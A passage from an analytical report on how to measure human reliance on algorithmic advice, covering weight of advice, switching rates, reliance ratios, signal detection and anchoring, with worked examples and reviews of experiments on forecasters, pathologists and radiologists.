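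Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in the average benefit of clinical history with and without the AI. The two findings are compatible, because a loss in the minority of cases where the history matters most may not show up in an average over all cases.

### When the average is right but the cases are wrong

The same problem affects any benchmark for a reviewer's average weight. Suppose in half the cases the reviewer knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, so the reviewer's typical error is 5 and the algorithm's is 10. In the other half, the figures are reversed. If the errors are independent, the justified weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Three reviewers, F, G and H, all have an average weight of 0.5.

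| Reviewer | Weight where the reviewer knows more | Weight where the algorithm knows more | Average weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

H follows the algorithm when it is likely to be wrong and resists it when it is likely to be right, so H would make smaller errors by ignoring it. An auditor who pooled all the cases would miss this, because they would calculate a justified weight of 0.5 and find nothing wrong with any of the cases.

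People often behave like G. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew more and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

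In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though its inner workings remained hidden. In a third, errors fell by 34% when people were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of something they alone knew. Both changes helped people decide when to depart from the algorithm, which a target for the average weight could not do.

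An auditor can look for such patterns by calculating actual and justified weights separately for each kind of case, such as patients with and without a relevant history. This requires enough cases of each kind.

### What the benchmark requires

An auditor needs the true answers to calculate a justified weight. With those, the auditor can run the regression from the previous section with the true value in place of the final judgment, instead of estimating s1, s2 and r separately. The result shows how far the reviewer should have moved. *Forecast combinations* describes a regression method of this kind, which Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984, and notes that it gives the same weights as the formula when the weights must add up to 1.

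For example, suppose a reviewer estimates three repair bills:

| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| $7,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $6,200 |
| $5,500 | $6,500 | $6,000 | $6,600 |

The reviewer moved halfway each time, so the actual weight is 0.5. The regression on the actual bills gives a justified weight of about 0.82. If these three cases were typical, the reviewer should have moved further.

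In many fields, the true answer is unknown, or known only for selected cases. A hospital may order further tests only for patients the radiologist found worrying, so it never learns whether some of the others were ill. A panel of experts, like the one Agarwal and colleagues used, avoids this selection, but the experts may make the same mistakes as the reviewer. Some of the reviewer's errors will then count as correct, and the estimate of the justified weight on the algorithm will be too low.

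The number of cases needed to estimate the justified weight depends heavily on how correlated the errors are. If s1 is 10, s2 is 5 and the errors are independent, the justified weight is 0.8, and an estimate from 100 cases has a standard error of about 0.04. If s1 and s2 are equal and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the justified weight is 0.5, and the standard error with 100 cases is about 0.22. The auditor could say only that the justified weight probably lies between 0.07 and 0.93, and would need about 3,000 cases to reach a standard error of 0.04.

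Forecasters have long struggled to estimate such weights. Kim and colleagues explain that uncertainty about the weights adds to the error of the combined forecast, which is why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than a simple average. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods that ignore correlations have tended to do better than methods that estimate them. Ignoring correlations may improve forecasts, but it doesn't suit an audit for deference, because assuming independent errors would set the justified weight at 0.8 in a case where complete adoption was the most accurate policy. Pooling reviewers provides more cases, but a weight that suits the group may be wrong for its best and worst members. Agarwal and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between radiologists.

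The formula also assumes that neither source is biased. Suppose the algorithm in the first example gave estimates that were 8 points too high on average. The justified weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if the reviewer didn't know this, but would stay at 0.8 if the reviewer knew and subtracted 8 points from each estimate. Reviewers who make such corrections will appear to depart from the advice even when they are using it well.

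Finally, the errors must be stable enough for past cases to help predict future ones. If the algorithm's typical error rose from 5 to 10 because it was used on a new group of patients, the justified weight would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. A reviewer who kept using 0.8 would have a typical error of 8.2 instead of 7.1. An auditor can keep up with such changes by using only recent cases, but having fewer cases makes the benchmark less precise. An organisation that updates its algorithm every few months may never collect enough outcomes from one version to estimate the justified weight.

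## How is deference measured when the decision is yes or no?

An official who approves or refuses loans can't move part of the way toward an algorithm's answer. If refusal counts as 0 and approval as 1, then when the official and the algorithm first disagree, the weight of advice is 0 if the official keeps the first answer and 1 if the official switches. When they agree from the start, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The average weight is therefore the share of initial disagreements in which the official switched.

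This share is the *switching rate*:

switching rate = initial disagreements that end on the algorithm's answer / all initial disagreements

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the same formula under the name *switch fraction*. In the example that opened this report, A switched in 10 of 50 disagreements (20%) and B in 260 of 300 (87%). Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 1% and 26%, but those figures depend on how often a reviewer initially disagrees as well as how readily the reviewer then switches.

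The switching rate doesn't capture changes in confidence that leave the decision the same. An official who goes from 95% to 55% sure of a refusal counts as unmoved, while one who goes from 51% to 49% counts as having switched.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to sort initial disagreements into four outcomes.

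| | Reviewer switches | Reviewer keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right, reviewer wrong at first | Correct reliance on AI | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Algorithm wrong, reviewer right at first | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives a ratio:

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on AI / all disagreements in which the algorithm is right

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all disagreements in which the reviewer is right

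A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both ratios. A reviewer who always switches scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never switches scores the reverse, so neither ratio means much without the other.

Papers use different names for the same outcome. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compare three schemes in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. A reviewer's switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "appropriate reliance" in the first, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

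### Two reviewers with the same switching rate

Suppose reviewers J and K each judge 1,000 cases, and each first disagrees with the algorithm in 100 of them. The algorithm is right in 80 of those 100. Each reviewer switches to the algorithm's answer in 70 of the 100.

| | J | K | Someone who always switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches where the algorithm is right (80 cases) | 68 | 56 | 80 |
| Switches where the algorithm is wrong (20 cases) | 2 | 14 | 20 |
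| Switching rate | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end, out of 100 | 86 | 62 | 80 |

J does better than someone who always follows the algorithm, because J keeps 18 right answers and rejects only 12 correct outputs. K keeps 6 right answers and rejects 24 correct outputs, switching 70% of the time whether the algorithm is right or wrong. K could expect the same score from choosing at random which 70% of answers to switch.

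*Beyond AI advice* treats this as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The *hit rate* is the probability of accepting correct advice, and the *false alarm rate* is the probability of accepting incorrect advice. Both rates include only cases where the person first disagreed with the advice. On a yes-or-no question, the hit rate equals the relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate equals 1 minus the relative self-reliance. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate is a simple measure of discrimination, which is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 for J and 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 for K.

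The standard signal detection model converts the two rates to z-scores, which are positions on a normal curve. The difference between the z-scores measures *sensitivity*, which is about 2.3 for J and 0 for K. The model separately estimates *response bias*, a general readiness to accept advice. A reviewer can therefore become more willing to follow the algorithm without getting better at telling when it is right.

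Some studies define over-reliance without using the first judgment. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of the AI's incorrect decisions that the participant's decision matched. Suppose J and the algorithm were both wrong in 45 of the 900 cases where they agreed from the start. The algorithm's errors would then total 65, and J's final answer matched 47 of them, so J's over-reliance by this definition is 72%. But J made 45 of those 47 errors before seeing the output, and switched to a wrong answer only twice.

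### What the ratios show in experiments

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty had a version in which participants made a decision before seeing the advice, and ten reported relative AI reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so their results may not carry over to professionals.

The table restates results from four experiments as hit and false alarm rates. The false alarm column shows how often people gave up a correct first answer when the AI was wrong.

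| Task and condition | Source | AI right: adopted its answer | AI wrong: gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, no explanations | Schemmer and colleagues | 30% | 28% |
| The same, with explanations | Schemmer and colleagues | 39% | 31% |
| Naming birds, no explanations | Casolin and colleagues | 41% | 11% |
| Telling three diseases apart, balanced AI | *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* | 55% | 42% |
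| The same, unbalanced AI | *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* | 12% | 25% |
| Predicting incomes, three AIs split | *More Isn't Always Better* | 46% | 40% |
| The same, three AIs unanimous | *More Isn't Always Better* | 90% | 79% |

Schemmer and colleagues analysed data from 199 participants, who each judged 16 hotel reviews. The table shows that participants who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that they were reluctant to switch at all, and not, as the researchers concluded from the group's relative self-reliance of 72%, that they could recognise wrong advice. The other group also saw highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI's advice. They adopted correct advice more often than the first group. They also adopted wrong advice slightly more often, but that increase was not statistically significant.

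In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right in 30 of the 60 participants saw. With the unbalanced model, relative AI reliance fell from 0.55 to 0.12 and relative self-reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.75. The study describes this as a shift toward self-reliance, but participants also became worse at telling good advice from bad, since they gave up correct answers about twice as often as they corrected wrong ones.

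Part of that failure may have been reasonable. The instructions said that dengue was very rare in Europe, but the cases for the unbalanced model included far more dengue than that suggests. Someone who believed the instructions would have rejected many correct diagnoses.

*More Isn't Always Better* gave people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. The number of AIs did not significantly affect how often people switched their answers, but whether the AIs agreed did. When people disagreed with the majority of three AIs in the income task, they switched to the majority's answer 84% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 44% of the time if they were split. Unanimity made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In the other two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting whether people would want a second date, participants who faced a unanimous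 panel switched slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

It still made sense for participants to follow unanimous AI panels more often, because those panels were more accurate than split ones. But among panels with the same level of agreement, participants could hardly tell which were right.

Averages like these also depend on how researchers combine participants. Casolin and colleagues show that if all cases go into one pool, people who are often wrong at first have more influence on relative AI reliance. Suppose one participant gives one wrong first answer and keeps it, and another gives two and corrects both. Their individual ratios are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 2/3. Calculating each person's ratio first avoids this unequal weighting, but a person with no disagreements of the relevant kind then has a ratio of 0/0. Casolin and colleagues enter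 50% for such people. An auditor would do better to leave the score blank, because there is no evidence to base it on.

### Why an accepted error need not be over-reliance

K accepted 14 of the algorithm's 20 wrong answers, and the four-outcome table counts each as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this way of counting in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, because reviewers have to choose before they know who is right. If the algorithm is right in 95% of similar disagreements, following it is the better choice in all of them, including the 5% where it turns out to be wrong.

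Counting errors can also lead to the wrong remedy. K accepts 70% of the algorithm's wrong answers and rejects only 30% of its correct ones, so a manager might tell K to follow the algorithm less. If K cut the switching rate to 60% without getting better at telling right advice from wrong, K would get about 56 answers right instead of 62. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count errors find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

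Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the switching rate, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare it with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one more likely to be right. A person over-relies on the AI if they switch more often than the ideal decision-maker, and under-relies if they switch less often.

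To see how this works, suppose that the information available in J's and K's cases sorts the 100 disagreements into three groups.

| What the information suggests | Cases | Algorithm right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours the algorithm | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| Favours the algorithm | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Favours the reviewer | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The *rational baseline* is the best score from treating every disagreement the same way. Always switching gives 80 right answers and never switching gives 20, so the baseline is 80. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. The ideal decision-maker switches in the first two groups and keeps the first answer in the third, which gives 69 + 8 + 17 = 94 right answers but still means accepting three wrong answers from the algorithm.

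The framework's next step is to calculate the best possible score at the reviewer's actual switching rate. With 70 switches, the best choice is to switch only in the first group, which gives 69 + 2 + 17 = 88. The drop from 94 to 88 is the *reliance loss*, caused by switching too rarely or too often. The drop from 88 to the reviewer's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, caused by switching in the wrong cases.

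| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 94 − 88 = 6 | 94 − 88 = 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 88 − 86 = 2 | 88 − 62 = 26 |

Both reviewers rely on the algorithm slightly too little, since the ideal switching rate is 80%. J would gain most from switching more often, while K needs to get better at telling when to switch.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 14 here. If a person's two losses then add up to more than 1, the person would have done better by applying one rule to every case. K's two losses add up to about 2.3.

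Losses are measured in the final score because a switching rate far from the ideal can be harmless. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information, every switching rate gives about the same result. Similarly, with numerical estimates, a small departure from the justified weight does little harm.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments:

- **Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan).** The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. People with AI advice scored below the baseline in almost every condition. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.
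- **Law school admission questions (Bansal and colleagues).** The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the two together beat the baseline. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants did switch more often than the ideal decision-maker, but this cost them very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases.
- **Predicting re-arrest (Fogliato and colleagues).** Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw both the case and the AI's prediction from the start. Reliance loss was lower for those who judged first, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

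The second result matters most for organisations that try to prevent over-reliance with general warnings about an algorithm. A warning may change how often people switch, but K and Bansal and colleagues' participants mainly had trouble choosing which cases to switch on.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text or personal profile, because there are no repeated cases to show how often each party is right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed data as the full truth. This gives the ideal decision-maker knowledge that nobody could have had, which makes people's losses look too large. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious benchmark.

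### When the first judgment already matches

All these measures leave out the cases where the reviewer agreed with the algorithm from the start, which make up 900 of the 1,000 cases for J and K. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' first and final decisions both matched the AI's in 69% of cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 19%, and their final decision differed from it in the other 12%. The switching rate was roughly 60%, but it is based on less than a third of the decisions.

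In the matching cases, the two recorded answers can't show what the reviewer would have done if the algorithm had disagreed. They also can't show whether the match discouraged the reviewer from checking further, as it might discourage a doctor who sees an estimate close to their own.

Confidence ratings show some of this hidden influence. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed themselves with an AI's help. Their confidence rose substantially when the AI confirmed their judgment but barely fell when it contradicted them, and they processed agreeing advice markedly faster. The study concludes that they favoured information that fitted their existing beliefs, as well as deferring to the AI.

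The difference in confidence is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people can change their answer. Suppose someone is 70% sure, and an AI with independent errors is right 80% of the time. If the AI agrees, the person should become 90% sure. If it disagrees, the person should switch and be 63% sure of the new answer. Even without any bias, confidence in the chosen answer rises by 20 points after agreement and falls by only 7 after disagreement. Asking how sure people are of their *first* answer would be a fairer test, since that confidence should drop from 70% to 37% when the AI disagrees.

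Confidence can also rise without good reason. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news with help from an AI, and their average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose whether or not the AI's labels agreed with the reference labels. Where the AI's labels were completely different from the reference labels, participants became more confident even though their own agreement with the reference fell from 26% to 18%. An auditor who knows the right answers can check for this by comparing reviewers' confidence after a match with how often the matching answers are correct. For J and K, 855 out of 900 matching answers are correct, or 95%.

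The right answers also show how many errors J shares with the algorithm. J's first judgments were right in 87.5% of all cases. If J's errors had been independent of the algorithm's, J would have made about 8 of the algorithm's 65 mistakes, but J made 45. J's agreement therefore raises the chance that the algorithm is right only from 93.5% to 95%. The overlap doesn't show whether J learned from the same material as the algorithm, found the same cases difficult, or picked up the algorithm's habits from working with it.

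*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* offers evidence that people can absorb an algorithm's bias. As participants worked with the unbalanced model, they chose dengue more and more often even before seeing its advice. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs confirmation. If the same happens at work, reviewers will disagree with the algorithm less often, and their record will show more independent agreement. An auditor can look for this by tracking first judgments over time. Reviewers should match the algorithm more often where it is right if they are learning something useful, but also where it is wrong if they are absorbing its bias.

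## Is moving toward the algorithm's answer anchoring or good use of evidence?

The doctor in the earlier example raised a risk estimate from 40 to 55 after seeing the algorithm's 60. The doctor may have decided that the algorithm is usually more accurate in such cases. Or seeing a higher number may have pulled the estimate upward, as might have happened even if that number had been chosen at random. We can't tell which happened from the record, because the three numbers would be the same in both cases.

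The classic demonstration of anchoring uses a number that carries no information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts a 1974 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 then estimated that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. Since the wheel gave no evidence about the United Nations, the gap shows that an irrelevant number influenced the estimates.

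An algorithm's output usually carries information, so a shift toward it could come from anchoring or from good use of evidence. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the number the same and changing what people believe about where it came from.

| What people see after their first judgment | What can move their final judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Second thoughts and inconsistency |
| A number they know to be random | Second thoughts, inconsistency and anchoring |
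| The same number, presented as advice | All of these, plus what they think the advice is worth |

If people move further toward a random number than they would by chance, the extra movement is anchoring. Any further movement when the same number is presented as advice is a response to its source.

In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019), *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, so they took the source into account, but the anchors still had a systematic effect on their final judgments. People's confidence was related to the weight they gave advice but not to the weight they gave anchors, which suggests that they did not regard the anchors as informative. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer.

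### Advice that people know is useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, tested for the same effect in the judge-advisor system. In four experiments, they described advice to the judges as useless, which justified giving it a weight of 0, but the judges' numerical estimates still moved systematically toward it. People can therefore give useless advice too much weight, even though they tend to give good advice too little.

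The shift toward the advice remained when Schultze and colleagues controlled for how far the judges used the advice intentionally. They controlled for this because the judges might have doubted that the advice was really worthless and used it on purpose. Judges might also give advice a token weight because an advisor they ignore might stop helping, a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that Treffenstädt describes.

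They also found that the anchoring effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. People may still treat good and bad advice differently, because any weight they deliberately give the advice adds to the anchoring effect.

An earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (Schultze, 2010), examined why people move toward advice even when it has no validity. Judges could not fully discount numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random, even though they had been told that the numbers had no validity. This was partly because they mistakenly saw some validity in the numbers, and partly because of selective recall. For example, a doctor who sees a 60 may briefly consider whether the risk could be 60, and so recall symptoms that fit a high risk. Those symptoms are then easier to remember when the doctor makes the final estimate.

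If anchoring works this way, asking reviewers to explain their revisions will not reliably expose it. The doctor could point to real symptoms and sincerely believe they were the reason for the change.

### Subtracting the pull

Because the anchoring pull seems to be the same for good and bad advice, an organisation could in principle measure and subtract it. Suppose reviewers give the algorithm's output an average weight of 0.5 and, in a separate test, give numbers they know to be random an average weight of 0.1. The difference, 0.4, is an estimate of the weight they chose to give the algorithm.

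This calculation assumes that anchoring and deliberate weighting simply add up. If the pull instead shifts the reviewer's own opinion before any weighing begins, the two combine differently. Let *p* be the pull and *d* the deliberate weight. The observed weight is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

With an observed weight of 0.5 and a pull of 0.1, *d* is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which is close to the 0.4 that subtraction gives. With a pull of 0.3, the gap is larger, as this formula gives 0.29 and subtraction gives 0.2.

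The test must also resemble the real work. The weight people give advice changes with its distance from their first judgment, and random numbers will often be much further away than a good algorithm's estimates. The organisation would therefore have to choose test numbers at distances similar to those of the algorithm's estimates. But numbers that are always fairly close to a reviewer's own estimates may start to look informative.

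Reviewers must also believe that the test numbers are worthless. If some suspect otherwise, as the 2010 dissertation suggests, the baseline will include some deliberate use, and subtracting it will remove too much. The average weight of 0.32 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisors described as poor can't serve as the baseline either, because a poor advisor's estimate can still deserve some weight. For example, if the advisor's typical error is twice the judge's and their errors are independent, the justified weight is 0.2.

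The weight that remains after subtraction is not necessarily justified either. It includes weight that reviewers gave because they overestimated the algorithm or feared trouble if they contradicted it. The baseline is also a group average, so it cannot show whether anchoring caused any particular revision.

### Is it a bias to follow an AI that you were told is accurate?

Researchers who study human-AI decisions often infer anchoring without a baseline of this kind. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models a person as multiplying three sets of odds, based on prior beliefs, the facts of the case and the AI's prediction. Each set is raised to an exponent, which is 1 for a rational person, and anchoring means that the exponent on the AI's prediction is above 1. But the experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, on the grounds that a larger exponent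 makes agreement more likely.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. They practised on 15 cases with feedback, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of those cases. They then moved on to 36 test cases, in which the researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, so only 58.3% of the predictions they saw were right.

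This difference makes the exponent hard to interpret. If an AI errs equally often in both directions, a prediction that is 85% reliable should multiply the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, while one that is 58.3% reliable should multiply them by only 1.4. Someone who multiplies the odds by 5.7 is perfectly rational (an exponent of 1) given the reliability the researchers stated, but severely biased (an exponent of about 5) given the reliability they showed.

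The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that was right in 60% of the 40 test cases. The AI lacked three useful facts that participants could see, such as how long a student studied each week. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time, and the four groups with AI assistance scored between 61.0% and 61.9%. The differences were much larger on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People working alone were right in 61.8% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in three of the assisted groups and 43.8% in the fourth, which was told whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the assisted groups' lower accuracy when the AI was wrong as an effect of anchoring bias.

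Collins objects that a loss that comes from using credible information is not a bias. He argues that participants had good reason to trust the AI, because they had been told it was 85% accurate and their practice cases confirmed it. To avoid any loss when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely in those cases, without knowing which they were. He also points out that the assisted groups did markedly better than people working alone when the AI was right.

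As Guo and colleagues argued about over-reliance, following the AI can be the best choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong. If the AI really were right 85% of the time, a person who was right 62% of the time alone and never more than 85% sure of their own answer should always follow it, even though their accuracy on the AI's errors would fall to zero. The loss of accuracy that Rastogi and colleagues found therefore does not prove anchoring.

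People agree more with an AI under time pressure, but this could reflect either anchoring or good use of evidence. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In the eight cases where the researchers had reversed the AI's prediction, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it. But people with less time also know less about the case, which is a good reason to rely more on an AI they believe is accurate. The effect itself is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the increase in disagreement runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second. The adjustment theory is also in doubt, because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that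 people adjust from anchors in a single direction.

Collins's argument shows that participants had a good reason to follow the AI, but not that this was their only reason. The judges in the useless-advice experiments had no such reason and still moved toward the advice. If this anchoring effect is the same whatever the quality of the advice, it probably also influenced people who had been told that the AI was 85% accurate. We cannot tell from Rastogi and colleagues' data how much it contributed, because no group saw predictions that it knew were random. We also cannot apply the size of the effect in numerical estimates to pass-or-fail predictions, where a small effect changes the answer only if the person was already close to undecided.

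The group that knew the AI's confidence comes closest to a test. Its members had grounds to discount the low-confidence predictions, yet they were 18 percentage points less accurate on the AI's low-confidence errors than people working alone. Anchoring could explain that gap, but they may also have thought that an AI with a stated accuracy of 85% was fairly reliable even when its confidence was "low".

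Collins goes further and argues that people usually anchor on AI too weakly. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. His claim is about the total weight people give to AI, and part of that weight can still come from anchoring, an involuntary pull toward the AI's answer. A reviewer might give an algorithm a weight of 0.4, of which 0.1 is anchoring, when 0.8 would be justified. Anchoring then makes the reviewer more accurate. If the algorithm later fails, anchoring makes the reviewer less accurate, and it will not fade as the reviewer loses trust, unlike the deliberate part of the weight.

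### When nobody knows how accurate the advice is

Reviewers often receive an algorithm's verdict without any figure for its accuracy. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that in this situation there is no unique Bayesian benchmark, because the right response depends on what the person assumes about the source. The size of a single shift toward the algorithm's answer therefore can't show whether the reviewer moved too far, though the pattern across many shifts is more informative.

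In the experiment, 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They were then told whether an AI judged the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Only half of the participants received details of the AI's training and accuracy. The study collected 60,252 pairs of estimates.

Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time announces "over 21". By Bayes' rule, someone who thought "over 21" was 50% likely should move up to 80%, a rise of 30 points. Someone who started at 5% should move up only to about 17%, a rise of 12 points. Participants did the opposite, moving furthest when the AI contradicted a very confident first estimate. They did this whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy.

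This looks more like a pull that grows with distance than a calculation based on evidence. However, participants stopped moving once their own estimate roughly agreed with the AI. After an "over 21" verdict, the average revision was close to zero for people who already put the probability above about 62%. A simple pull toward the top of the scale would have moved them too. In the models that best fit the averages, people move part of the way toward a belief consistent with the AI's verdict. Kovach and colleagues do not claim to have identified the psychological process. People whom the AI flatly contradicts may simply look at the face again and change their minds.

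### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Two recent medical studies tested for anchoring among specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least half of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. The experts first judged all the images alone, then judged them again after a two-week break with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

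The researchers used a regression like the one described earlier to predict the experts' final estimates. The experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues call the positive weight on the AI an anchoring effect, but good use of the AI would also produce a positive weight. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI, and without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

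The two-week gap kept the experts from remembering their first answers, but it creates a further problem because nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. Even unaided second estimates would have differed from the first, and on average they would have shifted toward the answers of an accurate AI.

Suppose, for example, that the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25. Each expert's estimate contains one error that recurs whenever they judge the same image and another that varies randomly between readings. Both errors have a standard deviation of 10, as do the AI's errors, and all the errors are independent. If the experts judged the images twice and never saw the AI's estimates, the same regression would still give those estimates a weight of 0.30. They help to predict the second reading because they help to identify the chance error in the first. The actual weight without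 exposure to the AI depends on how consistent the experts were, but some of the 0.44 probably has nothing to do with anchoring or advice.

Time pressure may have had a similar effect. Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 points when they had time and 15.3 when they were rushed. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried expert and its errors were independent of the experts' errors, the justified weight on its estimates would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 under time pressure, which is close to the increase the study observed. Rushed first estimates are also likely to contain more random error, which would raise the AI's weight in the regression even if nobody gave it more attention.

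Experience and confidence were also related to reliance, which the researchers scored here from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, and by 0.03 with each point of confidence in the unaided estimate. It rose by 0.08 with each point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate, but this doesn't show that confidence causes reliance, since people may feel more confident because they ended up near the AI's answer.

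The reliance score also ignores the direction of a change. An expert who goes from 40 to 30 after the AI suggests 60 has a weight of advice of −0.5 but a reliance score of 0.25. Experienced experts might therefore score lower partly because their estimates vary less from one reading to the next.

Finally, the researchers compared cases where the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate with cases where it was further away. The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. But the experts did not know which suggestions were inaccurate, so it was reasonable to give them some weight. The 0.74 may overstate the AI's influence, because selecting cases where the first estimate was poor also selects those where a second look would have improved it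 anyway.

One type of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, and the clearest harm occurred around that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to move from the wrong side to the correct one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but the average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

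### Radiologists and false aneurysm marks

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied nine radiologists who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI marks, at least four weeks apart. In each session, half of the scans had marks and half did not, so a general change between sessions would not favour either condition. When a scan had marks, the radiologists had to look at them before the original images.

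The scans contained 12 real aneurysms and 10 places where the AI had mistakenly marked a harmless feature. The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Each group had three readers, so there were 30 ratings of the falsely marked places per condition.

| Readers | False marks: rated 1 without AI | False marks: rated 1 with AI | Aneurysms found without AI | Aneurysms found with AI |
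|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

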